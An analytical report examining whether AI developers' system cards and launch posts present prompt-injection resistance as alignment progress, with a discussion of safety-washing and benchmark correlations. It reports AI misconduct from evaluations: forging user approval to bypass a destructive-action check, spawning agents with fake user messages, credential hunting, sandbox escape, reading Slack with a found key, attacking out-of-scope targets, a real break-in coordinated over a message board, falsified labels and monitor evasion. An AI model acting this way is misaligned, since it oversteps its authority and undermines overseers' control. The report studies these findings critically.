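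Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's weaker audit score partly to its greater willingness to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Yet the model was harder to hijack on Gray Swan's attacks, even though an injection that poses as a message from an employer relies on the model accepting such a claim. Perhaps models learn to reject these claims in tool results but still accept similar ones from the user's side of the conversation. Opus 5.5's weakness to instructions in pasted text would fit that explanation.

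Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when used inside the company, and Fable 5.1 sometimes appeared to forge statements from the user. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it by quoting a request to bypass the limit that the user had never written. In another, a second agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user, who had told Fable 5.1 only to "post". Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with a message claiming to be from the user, although auto mode blocked the command. This is close to a prompt injection with Fable 5.1 as the attacker. The model that best resisted false instructions on the outside benchmark therefore sometimes wrote them itself, although such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

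Anthropic's view is that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. If so, the same determination to finish a task could lead an agent both to ignore a distraction, such as a hidden line in an email, and to look for ways around a rule that blocks the task. This is only a hypothesis, and Astra is some evidence against it, because OpenAI trained it to resist injections while completing its tasks and it still respected restrictions more often than Sol.

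Training can also produce bad behavior that has nothing to do with attackers. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which rewarded guessing. Anthropic then tested its models on new tasks with the same obstacle, and every production Claude model looked for credentials in every run. These models include some that resist browser injection very well and some that resist it badly, so injection resistance made no difference on this test.

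The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is larger on the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage test than on Anthropic's own tests. The institute gave each model a transcript in which it appeared to have already begun compromising AI safety research, to see whether it would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6% of samples, Opus 4.8 in 0.8%, and Opus 5 in 2 of 1,482. But on the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts was about half as likely to succeed against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8.

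Sources disagree about whether Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection improved while its tendency to sabotage worsened. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that the model and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections and that the model became more prone to sabotage. Anthropic, summarising the same card, reports the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark and ranks Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. The two accounts probably rely on different tests.

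Opus 5.5 behaved differently across the three kinds of situation in the inbox cases. It was strong against injection and fairly restrained on its own initiative, but comparatively willing to help a malicious user. The evidence of restraint comes from Anthropic's tests of its newer models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain the model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

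### How many models it would take

The table covers only seven underlying models from two companies, and Opus 5 appears in four of its seven rows. This small sample is still enough to refute the rule that the more resistant of two models is always the better aligned, because each injection test has at least one exception.

Testing whether models that resist prompt injection also tend to be more aligned would require many models. If the two properties were unrelated, four models would still rank in the same order on both about one time in 24. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level. It would need more if many of them came from the same developer, because related models share much of their training, so they aren't independent evidence.

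Such a study could use existing benchmarks. *ASTRA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents, reviews tests that closely match the three inbox cases. InjecAgent covers indirect injection, as in case A. ToolEmu is closer to case B because it includes accidents caused by vague instructions, such as an agent that transfers money when the user only meant to check a balance. SafeArena corresponds to case C and has 250 harmful tasks for web agents, such as posting misinformation about vaccines. Dziemian and colleagues' competition shows that testing more than a dozen models from different companies is feasible, although it measured only injection.

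Researchers could test whether resistance in case A predicts good behaviour in B and C by running all three kinds of benchmark on the same few dozen models and controlling for general capability. The results would still not show whether a model is aligned in the narrowest sense, which is having no hidden aims. An agent can misread a vague request without having a hidden aim, and one that does have a hidden aim might take care to interpret every request correctly.

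### GPT-6 Astra outside its authorised scope

OpenAI's results for Astra are the clearest example of both measures improving at once. One alignment test looked at what the model did after a second model, which reviews risky commands, refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. In the other test, the obstacle was a software warning, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

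OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although no attacker had suggested this.

OpenAI's prompt-injection and alignment results agree partly because OpenAI teaches injection resistance as part of its alignment training, and because the message-board test in its alignment chapter measures whether agents obey strangers. Anthropic's audit has no equivalent score for obeying strangers.

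The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult, simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes went after targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for an outside open-source project, created fake identities to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so no real project was harmed.

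No attacker told Astra to do any of this, so these are large-scale versions of case B. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those cases it had recognised that the replies were automated. The same model withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. It was much less reliable at waiting for permission from someone with authority over it than at refusing orders from people without that authority.

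Two details make the finding less alarming. Clearer instructions removed nearly all of the behaviour, which suggests that Astra interpreted the limits of its task too loosely. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. If so, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real projects. The institute also found no sabotage in its separate, unprompted tests of AI safety research.

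Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo didn't consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's written reasoning than from that of earlier models.

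### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation exceeded their scope and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

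According to OpenAI, the incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a prepared target to capture a hidden piece of text, or "flag". OpenAI cites the break-in as a severe example of misaligned behaviour. It attributes most misalignment in coding work to agents that are too eager to finish and assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. OpenAI's account of the incident in Astra's card includes no outsider who planted instructions, so by that account the break-in wasn't a prompt injection.

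The message board makes the distinction less clear. An agent that joined because of another agent's post would have been acting on text from a party with no authority over it, as in case A, except that the party was another OpenAI agent. Better injection resistance might have kept some of the 700 out of the attack, but it would not have stopped the agents that started it.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test around the hardest ExploitGym problems. It placed a second flag in a vulnerable service outside the assigned target, where a well-behaved agent shouldn't look. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden service in 55.4% of runs. In 43% of sampled runs, Sol also speculated in its reasoning about other agents and how to contact them. Yet Sol had withstood 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, so its injection score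 did little to predict this behavior.

Astra never attacked the forbidden service, and it captured the intended flag legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges. Astra did attack targets outside its task in the UK institute's simulation, which also used hard cybersecurity problems but tempted the model with the open internet.

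## Do the cards and launch posts present injection results as alignment progress?

A model can resist hijacking and still exceed its authority, so a developer that calls a model better aligned needs evidence other than its injection results. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly provide it in their recent system cards. They report injection results under headings about agents or robustness, and they cite different tests when they claim better alignment. Shorter texts written for customers separate the two less clearly, especially Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Opus 4.5, which goes straight from an alignment claim to injection results.

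The table covers two Anthropic cards, the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. OpenAI published the *Safety overview* both inside the GPT-6 Astra card and as a separate webpage.

| Text | Heading above the injection result | Words for the result | Does it support an alignment claim? | Nearest caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 card | "Agentic safety" | Robust | No | Same section |
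| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | "Agentic safety" | Robust | No | Same section |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | "Robustness" | Robust | No, though a separate test with planted instructions comes under alignment | None in the section |
| OpenAI, safety overview | "More responsibly navigates browsing and workplace settings" | Robust, responsibly | No, but it shares a point with "misaligned" actions | None for injection |
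| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 announcement | "A step forward on safety" | Robustness, harder to trick | Not explicitly, but it follows one | A separate post |

### Two chapters in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both have a chapter on agentic safety, followed by an alignment assessment. The agentic safety chapter covers malicious users, influence campaigns and prompt injection, all cases where someone tries to misuse or hijack the agent. The alignment assessment begins with a list of behaviours Anthropic looked for in the model itself. In September, the list included lying, excusing harmful actions, trying to escape a sandbox and reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes that go against the spirit of a task. Neither card's list includes obeying instructions planted by a stranger.

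The executive summaries discuss prompt injection and alignment in neighbouring paragraphs. In the July summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 made its largest agentic safety gains in injection robustness, and in the next paragraph calls it the company's most aligned model to date. Anthropic bases the alignment claim on its automated behavioural audit, which has no dimension for injected instructions, but a hurried reader could take the injection gains as a reason for the claim.

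In the September summary, Anthropic calls the new model its most robust yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, then reports in a separate paragraph that it is slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic did not cite the injection result as evidence of alignment here, though this was an obvious place to do so if it regarded injection resistance that way.

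Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check the alignment chapter of the July card for misrepresentations and important omissions, giving it a near-final draft and access to many internal Slack channels. Mythos 5 judged the chapter honest but found two main gaps. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Mythos 5 also flagged inconsistencies between the chapter's summary and its sections, and Anthropic made revisions. A model from the same company is hardly an independent reviewer, but the September card shows that the injection results would also benefit from a comparison of summary and body.

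### Good news on page 3, bad news on page 86

The September summary has one clause about injection results, which correctly describes the model as Anthropic's most robust to date on an external benchmark. The summary omits two results that appear in the body of the card. On page 86, Anthropic reports that the stronger version of Shade succeeded on 56.87% of its attempts in coding environments. The body also shows that, with the injection probes off, Sonnet 5 was harder to hijack than Fable 5.1 in both coding tests and in the browser test.

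Anthropic had good reasons to choose the Gray Swan result. An outside company ran the test, which also covers other developers' models. Anthropic regards the 56.87% as a stress-test result, and every successful attack went through the fallback model, Opus 4.8. But Fable 5.1 users get the fallback too, and Anthropic could have briefly told them that Sonnet 5 did better in the coding and browser tests.

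In the same summary, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, that it may be harder to monitor, and that an external tester caught it reading files outside its sandbox. So the omission isn't part of a general habit of hiding bad news. Someone who reads only the summary will learn more about the model's alignment problems than about its injection problems.

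The summary also credits the benchmark result to Mythos 5.1, although Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, with fallback models answering 23% of requests. The two versions are the same underlying model and the fallback made little difference on this benchmark, so the claim probably holds for Mythos 5.1 too. But a reader of the summary can't tell that other models answered some of the requests.

Some of Anthropic's wording makes Fable 5.1 look worse than it is. The company calls 56.87% the attack success rate "without safeguards", meaning without the injection probes. A reader who took the phrase literally would blame Fable 5.1 for attacks that succeeded after the cybersecurity classifier had passed the requests to Opus 4.8.

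Other phrases are accurate but easy to misread. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most robust Opus-class model to date". That comparison leaves out Sonnet 5, which belongs to a different class, and customers who don't know Anthropic's product range could easily miss this. One heading did improve between the two cards. In July, the section on Anthropic's own tests was called "Robustness against adaptive attackers across surfaces". Anthropic dropped "adaptive attackers" from the title in September, which is more accurate because the September browser attacks were a fixed set.

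### "Responsibly" in the overview of GPT-6 Astra

In the third of seven points in its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. As evidence, it reports that Astra respected security boundaries and the limits of its authority more often in OpenAI's alignment tests, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work. OpenAI doesn't mention prompt injection in that point.

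Injection comes up in the sixth point, under the claim that Astra "more responsibly navigates browsing and workplace settings". OpenAI says Astra is more robust to prompt injection than Sol, takes fewer misaligned or destructive actions, and handles harmful requests more safely. These claims correspond, in order, to cases A, B and C from the inbox example.

In the body of the card, the same three results appear in separate chapters on robustness, alignment and model safety. In the overview, OpenAI groups them by the setting in which a customer would use the agent. This makes sense for a company that is about to give Astra access to its email and needs to know about all three dangers. OpenAI also writes that it "additionally" tested for misaligned actions, which presents those tests as separate from the injection tests.

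The problem with the wording is "responsibly", which suggests that a single trait explains all three results, when the injection tests only measured whether attacks worked. At least one close reader wasn't misled. A LessWrong commentary on the card, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains the sixth point as better robustness against prompt injections and destructive actions, which would be a more informative heading than OpenAI's.

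The overview contains no injection rates, so its readers can't tell how often attacks on Astra still succeed. Two points after the alignment claim, OpenAI prominently qualifies it by reporting that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could evade monitors of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions.

### What OpenAI changed on 9 September

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training, and how the test with a forbidden service related to Astra's training and the Hugging Face break-in. It also expanded the discussion of limitations. Observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and OpenAI now tells readers to weigh the good results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, and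 the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also removed a comparison chart from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded, "to reduce confusion".

These are substantial qualifications to a claim OpenAI made prominently at launch, and anyone who wrote about Astra in its first few days would have worked from the earlier text. The alignment point in the card's version of the overview now includes a sentence directing readers to the limitations. The separate webpage, dated 3 September, doesn't have that sentence, so people who read only that page still get the less qualified claim.

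OpenAI now puts cautions beside the perfect scores in the alignment chapter. For example, Astra never attacked the forbidden service, but OpenAI adds that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The injection section, where Astra scored 99.99% against direct attacks, has no similar warning. Instead, OpenAI writes that Astra has "saturated robustness". The word "saturated" seems to describe the test rather than Astra's robustness, since a different attacker might still find plenty of weaknesses.

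OpenAI's change log lists no corrections to the injection section. The alignment claim was stronger and needed the qualifications more, but the injection score depends on its test in much the same way.

### The Opus 4.5 announcement

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement is the strongest example of an injection result lending support to an alignment claim. Just before the safety section, Anthropic describes how Opus 4.5, playing an airline agent, got around a ban on changing a basic economy ticket by upgrading the cabin first. Anthropic considers that solution legitimate, but notes that clever ways around a rule can also be reward hacking. It adds that preventing "such misalignment" is one aim of the safety testing discussed in the next section, so readers start that section expecting to learn about misalignment.

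In the section "A step forward on safety", Anthropic first calls Opus 4.5 "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date" and says it suspects the model is the best-aligned frontier model from any developer. After a chart, Anthropic writes that customers want to know Claude can withstand hackers and criminals. It reports substantial progress against prompt injection and states that Opus 4.5 is harder to trick than any other frontier model. A second chart and a reference to the system card follow. Two sentences are about alignment and four are about injection.

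Anthropic never states that the injection results show better alignment. The alignment claim has its own chart and refers to the system card for support. Only the order of the paragraphs and the similar wording connect it to the injection results. "Robustly aligned" comes shortly before "robustness against prompt injection attacks", and a reader could reasonably think that both phrases refer to the same quality. But Anthropic also writes that Claude has the "street smarts" to avoid trouble, which presents resistance as a skill, since people with street smarts are hard to fool but don't necessarily have good intentions.

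Some readers merged the two claims. AINews' *Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Benchmark for Coding Agents and Safety* quotes the alignment claim in a section called "Safety and Alignment Improvements", then lists three improvements: less concerning behaviour, stronger resistance to prompt injection, and being harder to deceive with adversarial instructions. The last two look like the same result counted twice. C# Corner's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* separates the two claims in its heading, "Stronger alignment and resistance to attacks", but the text beneath presents them together as safety highlights.

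Two articles aren't enough to show how most people read the announcement. An experiment could test this by giving some readers the original and others a version with the two paragraphs under separate headings, then asking both groups what evidence Anthropic had for its alignment claim.

The layout has an innocent explanation. "Safety" is an umbrella term, and launch posts have readers with different concerns. A bank's security team wants to know about hijacking, a researcher wants to know about hidden goals, and neither is likely to read 150 pages to find out. A company that writes one short section for both will inevitably put unrelated results close together. That is enough to explain why injection and alignment share a section called "safety", so it would be unfair to infer a hidden argument from the shared section alone.

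It doesn't explain the missing caveats. In a companion post about its injection defences, Anthropic wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem", especially as models take more actions in the real world. That sentence would have fitted into the announcement after the claim that Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to trick. The alignment claim also lost a qualification. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the system card, notes that Anthropic's claim to have the most aligned frontier model came "with many subtleties". The announcement has only "we suspect", which covers the comparison with other developers but not with Anthropic's earlier models. In the card's abstract, Anthropic more modestly describes Opus 4.5 as "broadly well-aligned".

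### Launch texts in 2026

Anthropic was more careful when it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In a paragraph labelled "Alignment", it reported that its automated alignment assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the company's best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but Anthropic didn't present that result as alignment progress in the paragraph.

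OpenAI made a much bolder claim in September, when its launch post *GPT-6 Astra* introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The post's evidence for "aligned" is about boundaries, honesty and unintended harm. None of the six rows in its alignment table covers prompt injection.

Only one of those rows includes other companies' models. On OpenAI's internal test of safe computer use, Astra caused misaligned outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 18.3% for Fable 5. OpenAI ran all of them with the same generic tools and without its own products' extra protections, which seems fair. But this one comparison is narrow support for the claim "world's most aligned", since the test is OpenAI's own and the table includes no Google models.

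OpenAI was right to leave injection out of the table if "aligned" refers to a model's own conduct. The omission also suited OpenAI, because attacks succeeded far more often against Astra than against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's September benchmark, and an injection row would have shown OpenAI well behind. Anthropic had the best injection results in November 2025 and put them next to its alignment claim. Neither choice proves anything about motive, but the two companies supported the word "aligned" with different evidence.

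eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* got the connection right. It links the "most aligned" claim to tests of whether Astra respected restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope, and then points out the tension with Astra being harder to monitor. OpenAI had set out both points explicitly, which probably helped.

Anthropic mentions neither prompt injection nor alignment on the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its newest general-use model, so it does not present injection results as alignment progress there. It describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and refers readers to the system card for safety results. However, it advertises the model as able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and customers who want to use it that way have to open the card to learn how easily someone could hijack it.

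In its announcement of Gemini 3, Google claims better injection resistance but gives no attack success rate to support the claim. Zvi describes the accompanying card as a brief overview in which Google repeatedly mentions tests without giving the results, though he complains that Anthropic's much longer card sometimes does the same.

### How a zero became "solved"

The browser result for Opus 5 shows how a claim can change outside the card. On page 77, Anthropic reports that "With auto mode enabled", no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, and that Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well. The next sentence gives the rate without safeguards, 3.70%. Anthropic didn't include the zero in the executive summary, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opens with the model's abilities and price.

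Boris Cherny of Anthropic thought the injection results deserved more attention. In a comment that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the day after the release, Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and described the finding as "a bit buried in the system card". Opus 5 was Anthropic's least injectable model on the Gray Swan benchmark, but attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 in the card's browser and coding tests.

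A longer version of the comment appears in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. Cherny lists three layers of defence: "strong model alignment", the injection probes, and auto mode in Claude Code. Cherny says that together they reduce the success rate to about zero. But the card's zero is for browser tasks in Cowork, and the card contains no result for auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic also describes the model's own resistance in the card as robustness, while Cherny, an Anthropic employee, calls it alignment.

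Cherny's statement is the most direct link between alignment and injection resistance in any of these texts. The umbrella meaning of "safety" can't explain it, because Cherny used the word "alignment". The broad sense of alignment can, since on that view refusing a stranger's orders is part of serving the user. Cherny was explaining why attacks fail, not offering failed attacks as proof that the model is aligned. But someone who accepts that alignment makes a model hard to hijack may well assume that resistance to hijacking proves alignment.

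The Decoder's headline on 25 July was that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. The article's first paragraph reports the zero rate without the condition attached to it. In the second paragraph, The Decoder explains that the rate holds only with auto mode on, gives the higher rate for Opus 5 alone, and notes that Sonnet 5 did better. The article is accurate as a whole, but people who saw only the headline would credit the model alone with a result that also required two safeguards.

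The word "solved" came from The Decoder, not Anthropic. Anthropic writes in the card that preventing prompt injection remains one of its highest priorities, which suggests it doesn't consider the problem solved. The Decoder's headline overstated the security result, but the publication made no claim about alignment.

TechFeed's summary of the article then introduced a new mistake. It described Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Anthropic models that came second and third on the Gray Swan benchmark, as competitors' models. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, so TechFeed's readers would think the competition was much closer than it was.

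In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) used the same card but quoted its paragraph on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Those results support the improvement his headline claims.

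## Is the charge of safety-washing justified?

A developer can safety-wash by presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, or by letting a real safety result pass for evidence of something the test didn't measure. Prompt-injection results mostly don't seem to be a case of the first, since more capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack, but the second is harder to rule out. Anthropic came closest to it in its announcement of Opus 4.5, although it never cited its injection results there as evidence of alignment.

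### Two meanings of one word

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company uses environmental claims to look cleaner than it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave it a narrower technical meaning: misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. Suppose a developer trains a larger model that scores higher on a "safety" benchmark only because it has become better at answering questions. The developer would be safety-washing in this sense if it announced the higher score as progress on safety.

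Ren and colleagues describe several ways safety-washing happens. Companies report measures that track capability because they want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The field also tends to treat whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research. People can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" without meaning to, so safety-washing doesn't require bad faith.

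Other researchers use "safety-washing" more broadly, to mean public relations that makes a model or company look safer than the evidence warrants. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a developer that treats thorough documentation of a test as proof that the test was good, a practice unrelated to capability.

The two meanings of safety-washing require different evidence. Researchers have to compare many models to find out whether a safety test measures capability, but comparing a developer's words with the test is enough to show whether the developer has overstated a result.

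### How to detect relabelled capability

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. A model's capability score is the sum of w_j × z_ij over all 12 benchmarks, where z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, so models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others.

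Finally, they reversed each safety benchmark's scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and compared the benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical and −100% if they are exactly opposite. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure measured little that was new. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

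| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates the model's answers highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the model's answers | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| ANLI | The model isn't fooled by sentences that fooled older models | 81.5% |
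| AdvGLUE | The model copes with typos and misleading rewording | 65.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | The model resists jailbreak templates written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | The model resists jailbreaks that another AI writes and refines | −42.8% |

Ren and colleagues classified the first two benchmarks as alignment benchmarks, and concluded that a company could improve its alignment scores without improving safety. That was a fair criticism of the way many researchers measured alignment in 2024. It hardly applies to the alignment claims in recent system cards, because Anthropic's behavioural audit and OpenAI's tests of authorisation measure what a model does rather than whether people like its answers.

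In the robustness results, more capable models did much better on ANLI and AdvGLUE, where the difficulty is reading awkward text correctly, but slightly worse on the jailbreak tests. Prompt injection resembles a jailbreak more than a typo, since in both cases someone is trying to steer the model. But Ren and colleagues did not test injection against agents, and one of their main lessons was that intuition is a poor guide to which tests correlate with capability.

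An improvement can be real even if a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its users are safer. Ren and colleagues object to treating the improvement as evidence of safety work, because it would have come with the next larger model anyway. They also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that produced random numbers would have a correlation close to zero.

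### What later studies found

Later researchers have confirmed that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

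In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for using a version of the bias benchmark BBQ that tracked capability (76.8%) as a safety measure. In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score was often the only bias result in commercial model releases. Reporting only that score is a better example of relabelling capability as safety than anything in the injection results, and developers had less excuse for it after the 2024 criticism.

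Scores on tests of what a model chooses to do correlate much less with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models take up dangerous abilities when they get the chance, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse on a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models. A developer couldn't have improved its score on that test just by training a more capable model.

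Wang and colleagues also show that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Among seven models, they saw what looked like a clear trade-off between recognising harmless actions and refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished when they compared 18 models (+0.02). When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The system cards allow comparisons of injection resistance and alignment for only about seven underlying models, so an apparent pattern among those deserves the same suspicion.

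### Does injection resistance follow capability?

Gray Swan's two large competitions provide the most direct evidence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the earlier one, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and the much larger GPT-4.5 wasn't proportionally more resistant than GPT-4o. However, that competition mixed indirect injection with attacks by the user, and indirect injection succeeded far more often (27.1% compared with 5.7%).

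The 2026 competition covered only indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be hijacked less often, but the correlation of −0.31 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, likewise reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attack success did not vary consistently with capability.

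Thirteen models are too few to settle the matter, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is consistent with a fairly strong link or none at all. The study by Wang and colleagues adds some independent evidence because it includes the InjecAgent benchmark. Its published scores for 18 models give a rank correlation of about 0.29 between resisting injections and doing well on GPQA, which is also weak and below the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues counted as low.

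Within a single developer's range, whether more capable models resist prompt injection better depends on the test. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded less often against Anthropic's more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5.6 family showed the same pattern on Gray Swan's later benchmark, for which Schneier quotes success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. But OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded most often against Sol and least often against Luna. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, reports that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

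Weak models can also look more resistant than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes runs in which an attack failed only because the model broke down before producing anything usable. For example, an agent might fail to forward an email to an attacker only because it can't work out how to forward email. This could hide a real link between capability and resistance, since the least capable models' failures would count as resistance. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only valid outputs, and still found only a weak link.

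So the evidence counts against the charge that injection scores just measure capability. Within Anthropic's range, Sonnet 5 was harder to hijack in the browser than larger and more capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI also train specifically against injections, which is safety work by any reasonable definition. They could still be overstating what the scores show, even if the tests measure something quite distinct from capability.

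### Who has made the charge

Hardly anyone seems to have accused a developer of safety-washing over its prompt-injection results specifically. Most published criticism is about benchmarks, system cards or self-reporting in general, though some of it also applies to injection results.

Ren and colleagues make the broadest accusation: "Corporate entities often engage in safetywashing for the sake of appearances." They were not writing about a particular system card, and the only example they named was Google DeepMind's use of BBQ. The accusation is hard to apply to prompt-injection reporting because injection results correlate only weakly with capability. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's practice of publishing unflattering attack success rates measured without safeguards beside the zeros measured with them.

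In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to developers "checking their own homework" and point out that outsiders working from public information can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad findings. This is the most serious general criticism, because publishing some unflattering results can't prove there were no others. It applies directly to Anthropic's private browser environments and to GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal.

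The developers' best answer to the charge is that they use outside testers. Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research have tested recent models, and some of their findings were embarrassing. When Gray Swan discovered that it had run some tests with the wrong thinking setting, Anthropic published corrected results that were considerably worse for Opus 5.

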